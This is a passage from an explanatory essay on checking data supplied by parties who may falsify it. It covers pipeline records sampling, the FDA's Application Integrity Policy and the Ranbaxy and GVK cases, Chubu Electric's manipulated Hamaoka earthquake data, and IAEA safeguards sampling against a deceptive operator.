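The rule for expanding the sample is stricter than the one at Millstone, because a single contradictory result requires the operator to expand it. The operator also can't use favourable results to assign the pipe a higher grade than the one on record, except in a narrow case where the original grade is unknown. However, the operator designs the expanded sample itself, which is a weakness.

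### Populations built from doubtful files

The operator needs to know a pipe's grade, manufacturing process and age to put it in the right population for sampling, but the records of these may be wrong. PG&E's file listed the San Bruno section as seamless, so PG&E would have grouped it with seamless pipe. Clean results from other pipe in that group would have been no evidence about the five unusual pieces of welded steel in the section.

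A dig would have revealed the mismatch and triggered the expansion rule only if it was at the right spot. The burst section was 28 feet long, so a dig at a random point in a mile of pipe would have had only about a one in 190 chance of landing on it. Even if the file had been wrong about all 1,742 feet of the surrounding segment, a single random dig in that mile would have missed the segment two times in three. Even accurate strength readings on the steel would not have measured the flaw in the weld.

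Sampling is therefore a sensible way to find the usual grade of a large batch of pipe from one mill, laid by one crew, but it can easily miss a short stretch assembled from leftovers. A pressure test can find that stretch if it is too weak, even if nobody knows it exists. Where the federal rules let an operator calculate a pressure limit instead of testing, the result depends much more on whether the operator has grouped the pipe into the right populations.

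PG&E has completed all the projects in its safety plan and continues strength testing as a long-term programme. As of 7 August 2026, the federal sampling rule had not changed since 2019. Audubon's *Verification of Material Properties*, a brochure from an engineering contractor, gives two deadlines for reconfirming pressure limits: July 2028 for half of the work and July 2035, nearly 25 years after the explosion, for the rest.

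## Drug approvals: setting aside all data from an untrustworthy company or laboratory

In California, a pipe without reliable records could stay in the ground if it passed a new pressure test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable rule for companies whose data it no longer trusts. The agency stops reviewing their applications until they show that the data are genuine.

The FDA decides whether to approve a medicine mainly by reading what the manufacturer submits. A generic drug is a copy of an existing medicine, so its maker doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials. Instead, the maker usually submits a bioequivalence study, which checks whether the copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient into volunteers' blood at the same rate. It also submits stability tests, which show how long the product lasts in storage.

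In July 1988 a congressional subcommittee began investigating the generic drug industry. Investigators had found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities and eleven companies had falsified data by the time the FDA issued its guide *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), which set out what became known as the Application Integrity Policy.

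### How the policy works

The FDA invokes its *Application Integrity Policy* when it finds a pattern or practice of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about the reliability of a company's data. Under the policy's staff procedures, two errors or acts on a subject important to the evaluation are enough to form a pattern. Negligence and incompetence count, as fraud does, because they can make data just as unreliable.

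Reviewers then stop the scientific review of every affected application, which can mean all applications from one factory or from the whole company. In a validity assessment, the FDA investigates how far the wrongdoing spread, inspects the company and reviews an audit that the company commissions. If fraudulent data make an application unreliable, the FDA ordinarily refuses it, or starts to withdraw the approval if it has already granted one. It does so even if the company offers correct replacement data. The company has to file a new application, identify the false parts of the old one and have its most senior responsible official certify the new one. Otherwise a company caught submitting false data could replace them with the real results and lose little.

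A drug company always has to prove its case, but reviewers normally assume that the studies happened as described. Under the policy, the company must prove that they did before anyone considers the results. The FDA's inspectors look for "positive evidence" that the data are reliable, so finding no further fraud isn't enough. The burden of proof is completely reversed only for pending applications. To remove an approved drug from the market, the FDA still has to follow the ordinary legal procedure for withdrawal.

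Companies objected to the draft policy, arguing that fraud in one application is no reason to stop the others. The FDA replied in the preamble to *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) that every company that had given gratuities to FDA staff had also submitted fraudulent applications. It added that in most cases where investigators found fraud or discrepancies in one of a company's applications, they later found more in others. These companies were all part of a single scandal, so the pattern may not hold everywhere, but it is evidence that false data cluster within companies. The FDA also said that it could limit the assessment to a few applications if one person was wholly responsible and could not have affected the rest.

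One commenter called the halt a ban in disguise, which the FDA then had no authority to impose. The agency replied that it was only delaying its decision and could still approve the application later. Another commenter pointed out that a company that discovers fraud in its own files has no incentive to report it if it thinks the FDA is unlikely to find it. The agency agreed that this mattered but left the issue to its policy on penalties.

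### The audit and the way out

FDA's *Points to Consider for Internal Reviews and Corrective Action Operating Plans* (1991) recommends that an outside consultant with no part in the wrongdoing lead the company's audit. The consultant compares study reports with the raw data, then checks both against other evidence. Employees are asked to identify their own signatures, and the consultant checks time cards and holiday records to see whether they were at work on the recorded dates. Suppliers and shippers confirm deliveries. Purchase documents help show whether a machine named in the records existed, and its capacity shows whether it could have produced the stated quantity. The consultant also looks for private notebooks that contradict the official ones.

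The company may not alter the consultant's reports, including drafts, and the FDA receives the same final report as the company. The FDA still conducts its own investigation before accepting the findings. One commenter had warned the agency of a case in which a consultant missed false statements.

To have the policy lifted, the company must also carry out a corrective action plan, which includes removing the people involved from any authority over matters the FDA regulates. It withdraws questionable applications and may have to retest or recall products. Once inspectors have confirmed the work, the FDA can resume its reviews, but it must lift the policy from all affected applications at the same time.

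The FDA may still review and approve a product while the policy is in force if the product is medically necessary, if it promises an important advance, or if other manufacturers cannot supply enough of it.

### Ranbaxy

In February 2006, FDA inspectors visited a factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India belonging to Ranbaxy Laboratories, a large maker of generic drugs. They found hundreds of stability samples in refrigerators. Ranbaxy was supposed to keep such samples at room temperature, or in hotter and more humid conditions, and test them at fixed intervals. Workers had moved them from the test chambers to the refrigerators. If they had moved each sample on the right day, refrigeration might have done little more than preserve its condition until testing. But the logbooks did not identify the refrigerated samples or show how long they had been there, so nobody could be sure how long each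 one had spent in the test chambers.

FDA (2009) set out the rest of the evidence in a letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive on 25 February 2009. The company had reported tests as done at three, six, nine and twelve months when it had carried them out on the same day or within a few days of each other. It admitted in August 2006 that some of its dates were wrong, but later sent the FDA the same false dates again for two products. In 2008 inspectors found manufacturing records signed or initialled by employees who had not been in the factory on the dates shown.

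Ranbaxy and a consultant it had hired had meanwhile audited the stability data, and they reported in July 2007. In the pending applications they found 2,257 errors in test dates and 1,385 in results and specification limits. In 15 approved applications selected for audit they found 1,676 errors, an average of about 112 each. The corrected records were not reliable either. Ranbaxy submitted two sets of corrected reports for the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and some dates and results differed between the two. Only one set mentioned the refrigerators. The same three people had prepared, checked and approved the reports in both sets.

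The auditors verified 129 of the 239 refrigerated samples used for American applications, and all were within specification. (The others belonged to studies that Ranbaxy had discontinued.) Trustworthy results like these from a random sample would have given 95% confidence that fewer than 2.3% of such samples failed. But the auditors had to correct the dates in all 171 reports on the 129 samples, and found 122 instances of reports with wrongly copied values. In another application, Ranbaxy had recorded a pass for an impurity that exceeded its limit. The company told the FDA that none of its corrections to that application changed its conclusions about the drug's stability, yet it withdrew the type of packaging concerned.

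The FDA invoked the policy for all pending and approved applications containing data from Paonta Sahib, but not for Ranbaxy's other sites. Perrone's *FDA Halts Review of Drugs from Ranbaxy Plant* (2009) reported that false test results affected more than two dozen generics. The agency had already barred imports of the plant's drugs in September 2008. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Takes Regulatory Action against Ranbaxy India Plant* (2009) reported that the agency had no evidence that products already on the market failed their specifications. The letter also allowed the FDA to approve an individual product early if this was clearly in the interest of public health.

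The legal case took several more years to settle. In January 2012 the government filed a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. RAPS's *DOJ Files Groundbreaking Consent Decree* reported that Ranbaxy gave up any claim to a period of exclusive sales on three pending generics and agreed to fines of up to $30 million a year for any future untrue statements. In May 2013 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $500 million, according to FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*. That September the FDA barred Ranbaxy's Mohali factory, which the 2009 order had not covered, from making drugs for the American market.

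### One laboratory and hundreds of medicines

Many drug companies pay contract laboratories to run their bioequivalence studies. A dishonest laboratory can therefore undermine the approvals of companies that have done nothing wrong.

GVK Biosciences ran bioequivalence studies in Hyderabad. Inspectors found that staff had manipulated electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in some of them. These recordings are used to check the volunteers' health and play no part in the comparison of blood levels, so the European Medicines Agency (EMA) could have concluded that the bioequivalence results were unaffected. It instead doubted all the site's work because the manipulation was systematic, had gone on for at least five years and involved many members of staff, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA re-confirms drug suspensions due to faulty trial data from GVK Biosciences*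 (2015). This argument concerned the people and the site, and did not require an estimate of what share of the studies was false. It is a good argument if the same staff also handled the blood data, but weaker otherwise.

The EMA's scientific committee examined over 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines studied at the site. About 300 stayed on the market because the companies had enough supporting data from elsewhere, according to CPHI Online's *GVK Biosciences*. The committee recommended suspending about 700. It cleared one of the seven medicines that companies asked it to re-examine. EMA's *GVK Biosciences* (2015) announced the final recommendation on 21 May 2015 and said medicines critical to patients would remain available. Some of the 700 stayed on sale because patients had no alternative, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA recommends suspending licences for 700 drugs over flawed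 analyses* had reported in its coverage of the committee's first opinion.

The EMA used the same approach with Synapse Labs, a laboratory in Pune that had tested over 400 medicines for European companies. The Spanish medicines agency had inspected it and found irregularities in the study data. EMA's *Synapse* (2024) also describes weaknesses in the documentation and in the computer systems that managed the data. Weak computer systems are a stronger reason to distrust the laboratory's other studies than a single false entry would be, since they presumably handled many of them. In December 2023 the committee recommended suspending some of the medicines, and it confirmed the recommendation on 21 March 2024. ECA Academy's *EMA recommends Suspension of Medicines following GCP Inspection of a CRO* notes that the committee again considered bioequivalence data from other sources.

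Alternative data are not always available. At a third Indian laboratory, Panexcell, inspectors found exceptionally similar samples from different patients. The committee found no adequate data from elsewhere for any medicine tested there, and recommended suspending every medicine authorised based on its studies, according to CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*.

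At Byron, the company was able to answer doubts about its contractors by repeating their inspections, because most of the welds were still there to examine. A bioequivalence study, however, measures what happened in a volunteer's body on a particular day, so if the measurements cannot be trusted, another laboratory has to run a new study. Lachman Consultants' *Two Chinese Testing Labs Come Under Serious FDA Scrutiny* (2025) describes drug applications for which the FDA required companies either to repeat suspect studies at a different contractor or to justify relying on them.

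### Copied and invented device tests

Makers of medical devices also use outside laboratories, for instance to test whether a material irritates living tissue. On 20 February 2024, the FDA warned in a letter, *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions*, that more and more of these laboratories were inventing data or copying them from other companies' submissions. The agency said such data called the integrity of the whole file into question.

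A week later, inspectors visited Mid-Link, a laboratory in Tianjin. They found a study in which many animals had gained exactly 0.5 grams, which the laboratory's own study directors agreed was impossible, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA also found "highly improbable" data from guinea pigs at a second Chinese laboratory, SDWH. It sent both laboratories warning letters in September 2024, and in 2025 announced that it would reject all data from all their studies until they had dealt with the problems. According to the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, each had copied, falsified or otherwise invalidated data "in several instances". The FDA did not say how many submissions this affected. The announcement covered data for new submissions and did not remove any device from the market.

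By June 2026 the agency's notice linked to three such letters, according to Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026). One laboratory replied seven times to a June 2025 warning letter before the FDA concluded that the quality and integrity of its data "cannot be ensured".

The FDA expects device companies to verify results from outside laboratories themselves and to notice obviously impossible figures. It concedes that a company may be unable to tell that a laboratory has copied results from someone else's submission. The FDA is better placed to find such copies because it receives submissions from competing companies. It would be unfair to blame a company for missing copied results, but it would also make no sense to accept the data because the company acted in good faith, which does not make them true.

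### Sound data and patients who need the drug

The main objection to these measures is that they reject good studies along with bad ones, so a patient may lose a sound medicine because somebody falsified a different study. The EMA said it had no evidence of harm or lack of effectiveness linked to the GVK studies, and the FDA acknowledges that its refusals can delay new devices and disrupt supplies.

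The usual reply is that a dishonest laboratory's favourable results tell the regulator nothing, because it may have changed the unfavourable ones. Suppose a share b of generic copies are not equivalent to the original. An honest study passes a bad copy with probability α and a good copy with probability β. If the laboratory turns a share f of its failures into passes, the chance that a copy with a passing result is bad is

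b[α + (1 − α)f] / {b[α + (1 − α)f] + (1 − b)[β + (1 − β)f]}

For illustration, let b be 10%, α 5% and β 90%.

| Share of failures turned into passes | Chance that a passing copy is bad |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| All | 10% |

If the laboratory changes every failure to a pass, the regulator learns nothing from its passing results. With less fraud, the studies still carry some information, so the usual reply is overstated. However, the regulator doesn't know f, and the laboratory can't establish it from doubtful records. The FDA made much the same point to Eurofins, a testing company whose analysts had recorded some microbiological results and left out others. Eurofins reviewed its records, interviewed the analysts and concluded that the results were valid. The FDA saw no basis for confirming them afterwards, according to BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins'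 selective recording that 'compromises' data*.

The table also shows why an absence of reported harm proves little. In this example, nine in ten copies would be good even if the laboratory changed every failing result. Doctors would probably not notice that a few of the others delivered somewhat too little of the drug.

Repeating the studies would show how much good data the regulators had thrown out, but there seems to be no published count of how often new studies confirmed the original results from GVK or Synapse. The 300 products that GVK's customers supported with other data are not a substitute for that count, because the companies that had such data may differ from the rest. Ranbaxy's 129 passing samples are better evidence, but they were part of the company's own audit.

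Regulators could have had an independent laboratory repeat the studies for a random sample of the 700 suspended GVK products. But even if all the products in a sample of 59 had passed, about 30 of the others could still have been bad, and nobody would have known which. A patient takes a particular medicine, so it makes sense to ask for evidence about every medicine. Japan's nuclear regulator faced a different problem in 2026, when it stopped its safety review of the Hamaoka reactors over earthquake data that applied to the whole site.

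The exemptions for essential medicines let some patients continue treatment while the company produces separate proof for each product. Regulators can grant these exemptions and still reject the data, because a medicine without a valid study may still be more likely to work than not, and stopping it can be the greater risk for a patient with no alternative. But an exemption is not evidence that the medicine works, so the company should still have to repeat the study.

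## Hamaoka, 2026: a reactor safety review stopped over earthquake data

Hamaoka is a nuclear station on Japan's Pacific coast, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo. Experts expect a huge earthquake in the area, along the Nankai Trough. The station's reactors have been idle since 2011, when the government asked the owner, Chubu Electric Power, to shut them down after the Fukushima disaster. To restart Units 3 and 4, Chubu had to satisfy Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that the reactors met stricter safety rules. Chubu applied for Unit 4 in February 2014 and for Unit 3 in June 2015. On 5 January 2026 it announced that it might have underestimated the earthquake risk, because staff had apparently selected favourable data.

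### One wave out of twenty

A design-basis ground motion is the strongest shaking that engineers assume could occur at a site, and they check the plant's buildings and equipment against it. In September 2023 the NRA approved Chubu's estimate of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, according to The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*.

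CNIC (2026), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, describes two ways engineers can estimate the shaking. One is a formula, fitted to records of past earthquakes, that calculates the shaking from an earthquake's size and distance. The other is a computer simulation of how a rupture spreads across a particular fault. The misconduct at Hamaoka concerned the simulations.

Nobody can predict exactly how a rupture will spread, so the simulation fills in some details with random numbers. Different random numbers produce different seismic waves from the same fault. Chubu told the NRA that for each case it calculated 20 waves and chose the one closest to their average to represent the case. The company presented 225 of these representative waves, covering various faults and assumptions.

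The procedure is fair if the engineers settle on the 20 waves before seeing the results. Chubu Electric (2026) reported to the government on 31 March that staff had broken this condition in two ways. From about 2012 at the latest, they had many sets of 20 waves calculated, perhaps 100 sets, and then picked one. From 2018 they also picked a wave that was not the closest to its set's average, and then chose 19 others so that it became the closest.

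For some faults, staff put all the waves into a spreadsheet and picked the representative wave from those within the company's existing design limit, which came from the formula method. For certain combined earthquakes, they accepted waves somewhat above the limit and consulted the engineers who designed the buildings and equipment before choosing. Staff were using the design limit to choose the simulations that should have tested it independently.

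To see how large the bias could be, suppose a wave's strength were a single number that followed a bell curve. With one honest set, about half of all possible waves would be stronger than the representative one. If staff made 100 sets and took the weakest representative, nearly three-quarters would be stronger. If they built a set from the weakest 20 of all 2,000 waves, more than 99% of the waves would be stronger than its representative. These are extreme cases. Real waves shake the ground in three directions and at many frequencies, and 20 similar waves might attract attention. The contractor's reports leave out the waves that staff rejected, so they do not show how much staff skewed the selection.

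Both practices produced sets that followed the stated rule, since the representative wave was the closest to the average of the 20 waves in its set. A reviewer could have checked every such set submitted to the NRA and found nothing wrong, so q in the detection formula was zero.

### Internal warnings and an outside tip

In August 2018, people in Chubu's nuclear civil engineering department pointed out that the review documents did not explain how the company selected its waves. In January 2019, the company told the NRA that it used the 20-wave procedure, although it was using the other two. Colleagues kept objecting, but nobody corrected the documents. Whistleblowers raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, and senior management dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

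An outside source reported the problem to the NRA through its whistleblower system in February 2025, according to The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). The NRA contacted Chubu in May. After the first meeting, Chubu's staff told the president that they could explain the matter technically.

At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, the NRA asked for the contractor's original reports on the calculations and for documents showing what Chubu had told the contractor to do. Within four weeks the department admitted to the company's compliance office that it had no reasonable explanation for what the reports contained, an admission that five months of meetings had not produced. The company informed the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January.

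### What investigators established

By March, Chubu had confirmed from the contractor's reports that staff had chosen among many sets in at least 105 of the 225 cases and had built a set around a chosen wave in at least three. It could not classify 77 others. In the remaining 40, staff had reused random numbers from a related case. Employees had said in interviews that they built sets around a chosen wave in 80 cases, which are probably the three confirmed cases and the 77 unclassified ones.

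A committee of outside lawyers went further and found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). That total must include at least 23 of the 40 cases with reused random numbers, which is plausible because a case that copies its random numbers from a manipulated one can inherit the bias.

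The committee also found that management had harshly reprimanded the restart team for delays, which may have pushed staff into wrongdoing. The president, Kingo Hayashi, and the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, both resigned, although the committee did not directly link either of them to the manipulation, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

On 1 July the NRA's staff reported that the company had continued the misconduct after their investigation began (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026)) and had overwritten data. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said only that he suspected a cover-up, and told his staff to find out whether executives were involved, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). By late September Jiji Press was reporting the attempted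 cover-up as fact.

The effect on safety is much less clear. As of March, Chubu had not worked out what results the proper method would have given. The approved 1,200 gal may be too low, but a biased wave affects the final figure only if a properly chosen one would have raised it, so some of the 208 cases may have made no difference.

### The NRA halts the review

The NRA suspended the review in late December 2025. At its public meeting on 7 January, Yamanaka called the case a fabrication of safety data. Afterwards he said, "I expect the screening process to go back to square one," according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped* (2026). The NRA had not yet formally decided to scrap the review.

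On 14 January the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) ordered the company to report the facts, the causes, the outside committee's findings, any similar cases in the same application, and corrective measures. The facts were due by 31 March and the rest later. The authority did not ask for a corrected ground motion. Inspections under the reactor law began on 26 January.

After the July findings, the NRA planned to decide on its response as early as that summer. Before it did, the company announced on 14 September that it would withdraw both applications. It confirmed the withdrawal on 25 September, so the NRA never had to rule on whether to reject the applications. According to Jiji Press, this was the first time an operator's misconduct had led to a withdrawal. The Mainichi's *Japanese nuclear power firm inspected following mass data alterations* (2020) reported an earlier case, in which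 the NRA temporarily halted its review of the Tsuruga 2 reactor after finding 80 alterations and deletions in geological documents.

### Why the reviewers did not notice

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (2023) had told operators, in a notice about mistakes in their documents, that it conducts reviews on the assumption that applicants supply accurate information in good time. It treated errors mainly as a cause of delay and did not require operators to do anything about them.

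In January 2026 the commissioners blamed the company. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Reiko Kanda said the NRA had conducted its review in good faith, and Koshun Yamaoka, who oversaw the earthquake review, said the company had manipulated diagrams to make its data look plausible. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why nobody had asked for the contractor's reports earlier. In May 2018 the NRA had already told Chubu to find out why its documents on natural hazards kept omitting necessary evidence. The company responded by appointing an expert from outside the earthquake team to check the documents. The NRA could have sampled the original calculations then.

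In January 2024 a second group of experts, a council advising the prefecture where the plant stands, discussed the ground motion that the NRA had just approved (Shizuoka Prefecture, 2024). The council's aim was to examine what Chubu was telling the NRA and inform residents, so it too was relying on Chubu's account.

On 7 January Yamanaka said he had no plans for the time being for the NRA to check other operators, because reviews and inspections had revealed no signs of similar misconduct elsewhere. FoE Japan (2026), an environmental group, replied that an outside tip, not the NRA's own reviews, had exposed the Hamaoka case. It wanted the NRA to examine other plants and to pause its final checks at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which was about to restart.

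FoE Japan was right about the evidence. The NRA's reviews had shown no sign of fabrication at Hamaoka either, so finding none at other plants was weak evidence that their data were sound. Pausing every restart would have been a large step to take because of one company's fraud, but the NRA had a less disruptive option. It could have drawn some cases at random from each operator's application, obtained the contractors' original reports, and had someone repeat the simulations with random numbers that the operator had not chosen.

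### Why corrected waves were not enough

The earthquake calculations are easier to replace than a drug study, because anyone with the fault models can run them again. An independent laboratory could have recalculated all 225 cases under a rule fixed in advance. The NRA could then have kept the rest of the review, which had taken more than a decade. This would have been reasonable if the misconduct had been limited to the waves.

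Chubu offered some evidence that it was. For Unit 4, its staff compared about 44,000 pages of review documents with the supporting technical papers, and read about 78,000 pages of those papers for signs of improper instructions to contractors. The groups that had written the documents checked them twice. By March, other groups in the nuclear division had repeated the second check but not the first. Staff found no similar cases, but had not yet checked the calculation of the ground motion itself.

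This was full verification of a large set of documents, but the company's own nuclear division carried it out. Chubu acknowledged that it could not detect misconduct that had left no trace in the papers. The earthquake cases give a rough idea of how often misconduct leaves no trace. If the employees were right about the 80 cases, the manipulation was visible in the contractor's reports in 108 of 185 manipulated cases, or 58%. A check with that detection rate would probably have found at least one of several similar cases elsewhere, provided the checkers reported what they saw. It could easily have missed a single case or a different kind of manipulation.

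There were other reasons to distrust the nuclear division. From 2013 it had asked contractors to change the specifications of safety works without involving the purchasing department, and its managers later kept the resulting claims from the board, according to Chubu Electric (2026). The company had also claimed decommissioning funds for Units 1 and 2 using reports that did not match the progress of the work, and by 25 September it had found 18 faulty reports. These findings make it less likely that the problem with the earthquake data was an isolated lapse by one team, though they do not prove that the rest of the safety application was false.

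Yamaoka thought the manipulation had overturned the premise of the review. In September, an NRA official said that the application was not trustworthy and that nobody knew how long it would take to make it so, Jiji Press reported. Chubu itself concluded that keeping the applications "would not be appropriate", citing doubts about the documents and its own conduct during the review. The attempted concealment was probably the best reason to start again. Recalculating the waves would have corrected the false input, but the NRA would still have depended on the same division to answer its questions.

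Restarting the review also caused less disruption in the short term than it would have at a working plant. The reactors were already idle, so the decision did not cut off anyone's electricity.

### What a new application must redo

If Chubu applies again, the NRA will restart its review from the beginning, according to Jiji Press. That is more drastic than the outcome at Diablo Canyon, where the NRC suspended the licence and later restored it. It is closer to the FDA's Application Integrity Policy, which requires a company to replace a fraudulent application with a new one.

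The company will have to recalculate the ground motion and then every assessment of buildings, equipment and foundations that depends on it. Other work, such as the estimate of the largest tsunami, which the NRA approved in October 2024, does not depend on the seismic waves. Chubu could submit the same surveys again, but the NRA would have to reconsider whether to trust them.

Some earlier conclusions deserve more trust than others. In 2018 the NRA told the company to include an earthquake on the nearby A-17 fault and to assume that ruptures could start closer to the surface. The company had originally argued that A-17 was not an active fault it needed to consider. Both changes made the assumptions more severe, so a wish to understate the risk cannot explain them. They also forced the company to recalculate its waves, and during this work staff began to build sets around waves they had already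 chosen.

Restarting the whole review also affects matters unrelated to the fraud. Chubu had added a planned dry storage facility for spent fuel to the Unit 4 application, according to its briefing for a nearby city (Chubu Electric, 2026), so withdrawing the application presumably ended the review of that facility too.

The delay may also shorten the reactors' working lives. Japan normally limits reactors to 60 years of operation, but a law that took full effect in 2025 lets operators add the time spent under review, except for shutdowns they are responsible for. Jiji Press therefore thought Hamaoka would struggle to qualify for the extra time. Unit 3 is already 39 years old and Unit 4 is 33.

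### The company and its neighbours

Shizuoka's governor, Yasutomo Suzuki, said the affair had damaged public trust in the company and in nuclear power. In a letter of 21 January, Shizuoka Prefecture (2026) asked the NRA to find the cause, publish the effect on local safety and reconsider how it conducts reviews. The mayor of Omaezaki, where the plant stands, thought the misconduct could greatly affect the safety evaluation. The mayor of neighbouring Kakegawa demanded a thorough investigation and an explanation to residents, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

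Chubu apologised repeatedly but said in September that it would reapply after reforming its organisation. On 26 November it submitted a business improvement plan to the industry minister and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, including Katsuno, who was president when the misconduct occurred. It did not punish Hayashi, because it had not confirmed that he was directly involved, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

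## Nuclear safeguards: sampling designed for an operator who may lie

American and Japanese regulators stopped relying on Ranbaxy's and Chubu's data once the misconduct came to light. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether governments are keeping nuclear material out of weapons, plans from the start for the possibility of lying, and it still relies on samples.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to build any and signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares all its nuclear material and lets inspectors verify the declaration. The inspectors look for diversion, which means secretly taking some of the material for weapons. The state that might do this also keeps the accounts and controls the sites.

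### From the accounts to the containers

Inspectors begin with an audit, comparing a facility's ledgers with the reports the government has sent to the IAEA and with supporting papers such as shipping documents. Papers can agree with each other and still be false, as at Hamaoka, so the audit is only the first step.

The inspectors then group similar items on the facility's list, such as drums of uranium oxide or cans of plutonium. They count the items in each group and draw some at random to measure with their own instruments. An IAEA manual on inspection statistics covers drawing the sample with a table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer. With any of these methods, the inspectors select the items and the operator cannot predict which ones.

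Inspectors also seal containers and install cameras. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they have good reason to believe that the contents have not changed since the last measurement. An operator could also move the same material between buildings and present it twice. In August 1992 inspectors in South Africa verified the stocks of different facilities at nearly the same time, which makes such double counting much harder.

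### How many containers to measure

If d of N items are false, the chance that a random sample of n includes none of them is roughly (1 − n/N)^d, as in the first section. The planners decide what chance of missing a diversion they will accept, call it β, and solve for n:

(1 − n/N)^d = β

1 − n/N = β^(1/d)

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers and a diverter would have to falsify ten. For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05. Its tenth root is about 0.741, so the inspectors must measure 259 containers. For a 50% chance, they need to measure only 67. The formula slightly overstates the required sample; the exact number in the first case is 258. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports a difference of at most three items in all cases relevant to safeguards.

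The IAEA can say how many false items its inspectors should look for, whereas nobody at Diablo Canyon could say how many errors the verifiers should look for. The IAEA plans against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If each container holds 0.8 kilograms, a diverter has to empty ten. The planners assume that he empties each one completely, since this minimizes the number of false items. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* describes the diversion in this way.

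The table shows how the sample changes with the amount in each of the 1,000 containers.

| Plutonium per container | Containers to empty (d) | Sample for 50% detection | Sample for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 500 | 950 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 160 | 528 |
| 0.8 kg | 10 | 67 | 259 |
| 0.08 kg | 100 | 7 | 30 |

Sampling works well here only when a diverter has to falsify many items to get enough material.

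Real containers hold different amounts, and a diverter would presumably choose the fullest. If he could get 8 kilograms from eight containers instead of ten, inspectors who sampled 259 containers would catch him about 91% of the time rather than 95%.

### Cheap measurements and precise ones

A diverter could also take a little material from each of many containers. Inspectors would not notice this by counting the containers, and might also miss it with a quick measurement. According to Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that measure radiation from outside a container have an uncertainty of 1% to 10%. Chemical and physical analysis of a sample in a laboratory reduces this to between 0.1% and 1%, but takes far more work.

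A diverter who takes less plutonium from each container must falsify more containers to steal the same amount, so inspectors need fewer samples to include one. Suppose the diverter takes a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 containers out of 1,000. An instrument with a 5% uncertainty could easily miss the loss. But inspectors need to draw only 30 containers for a 95% chance of including at least one false one, which is few enough to send material from each to a laboratory. They therefore make many cheap measurements to catch empty containers and a few precise ones to catch containers with only some plutonium missing.

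If the operator takes 1% from each of the 1,000 containers, every container in the sample is short, but by so little that even a laboratory might not be able to confirm the shortage in any single one. Inspectors therefore also add up the differences between their figures and the operator's. Honest errors tend to cancel out, while a consistent shortfall grows with each measurement. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, saw value in a method of setting sample sizes in which the chance of detection depends only on the total amount falsified, however the operator spreads it.

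Measurement errors also cause false alarms. If a correctly declared container looked suspicious one time in 400, a sample of 259 such containers would produce at least one false alarm nearly half the time. A single odd result is therefore a reason to measure again, not proof of diversion.

### Choosing a sample against an opponent

Unlike a bad weld, someone diverting nuclear material can study how inspectors work before deciding what to take. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) treat the problem as a game between an inspector and a party that may want to break the rules. They assume that any violation is strategic and look for the best inspection scheme, which ideally makes obeying the rules the other side's best choice.

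If inspectors always opened the containers nearest the door, an operator diverting material would empty those at the back. When they draw at random from similar containers, he gains nothing by choosing one over another, even if he knows the method and the sample size, as long as he can't predict the draw. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector announces the procedure beforehand, and argue that under reasonable assumptions the other side will then comply. A judgement sample is riskier here because a well-informed operator may guess what an expert would pick.

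The other result concerns how large the chance of detection has to be. Suppose that, compared with obeying the rules, a successful diversion is worth G to a state and getting caught costs it L. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings an average gain of (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative when

p > G / (G + L)

If the state would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, any chance of detection above 50% should deter it, and inspecting 68 of the 1,000 containers would be enough. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold falls to 10% and the sample to about 11. If the loss is only a third of the gain, the threshold rises to 75% and the sample to 130. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating with a sample that would often fail to detect it. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the official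 objective of safeguards, which includes "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

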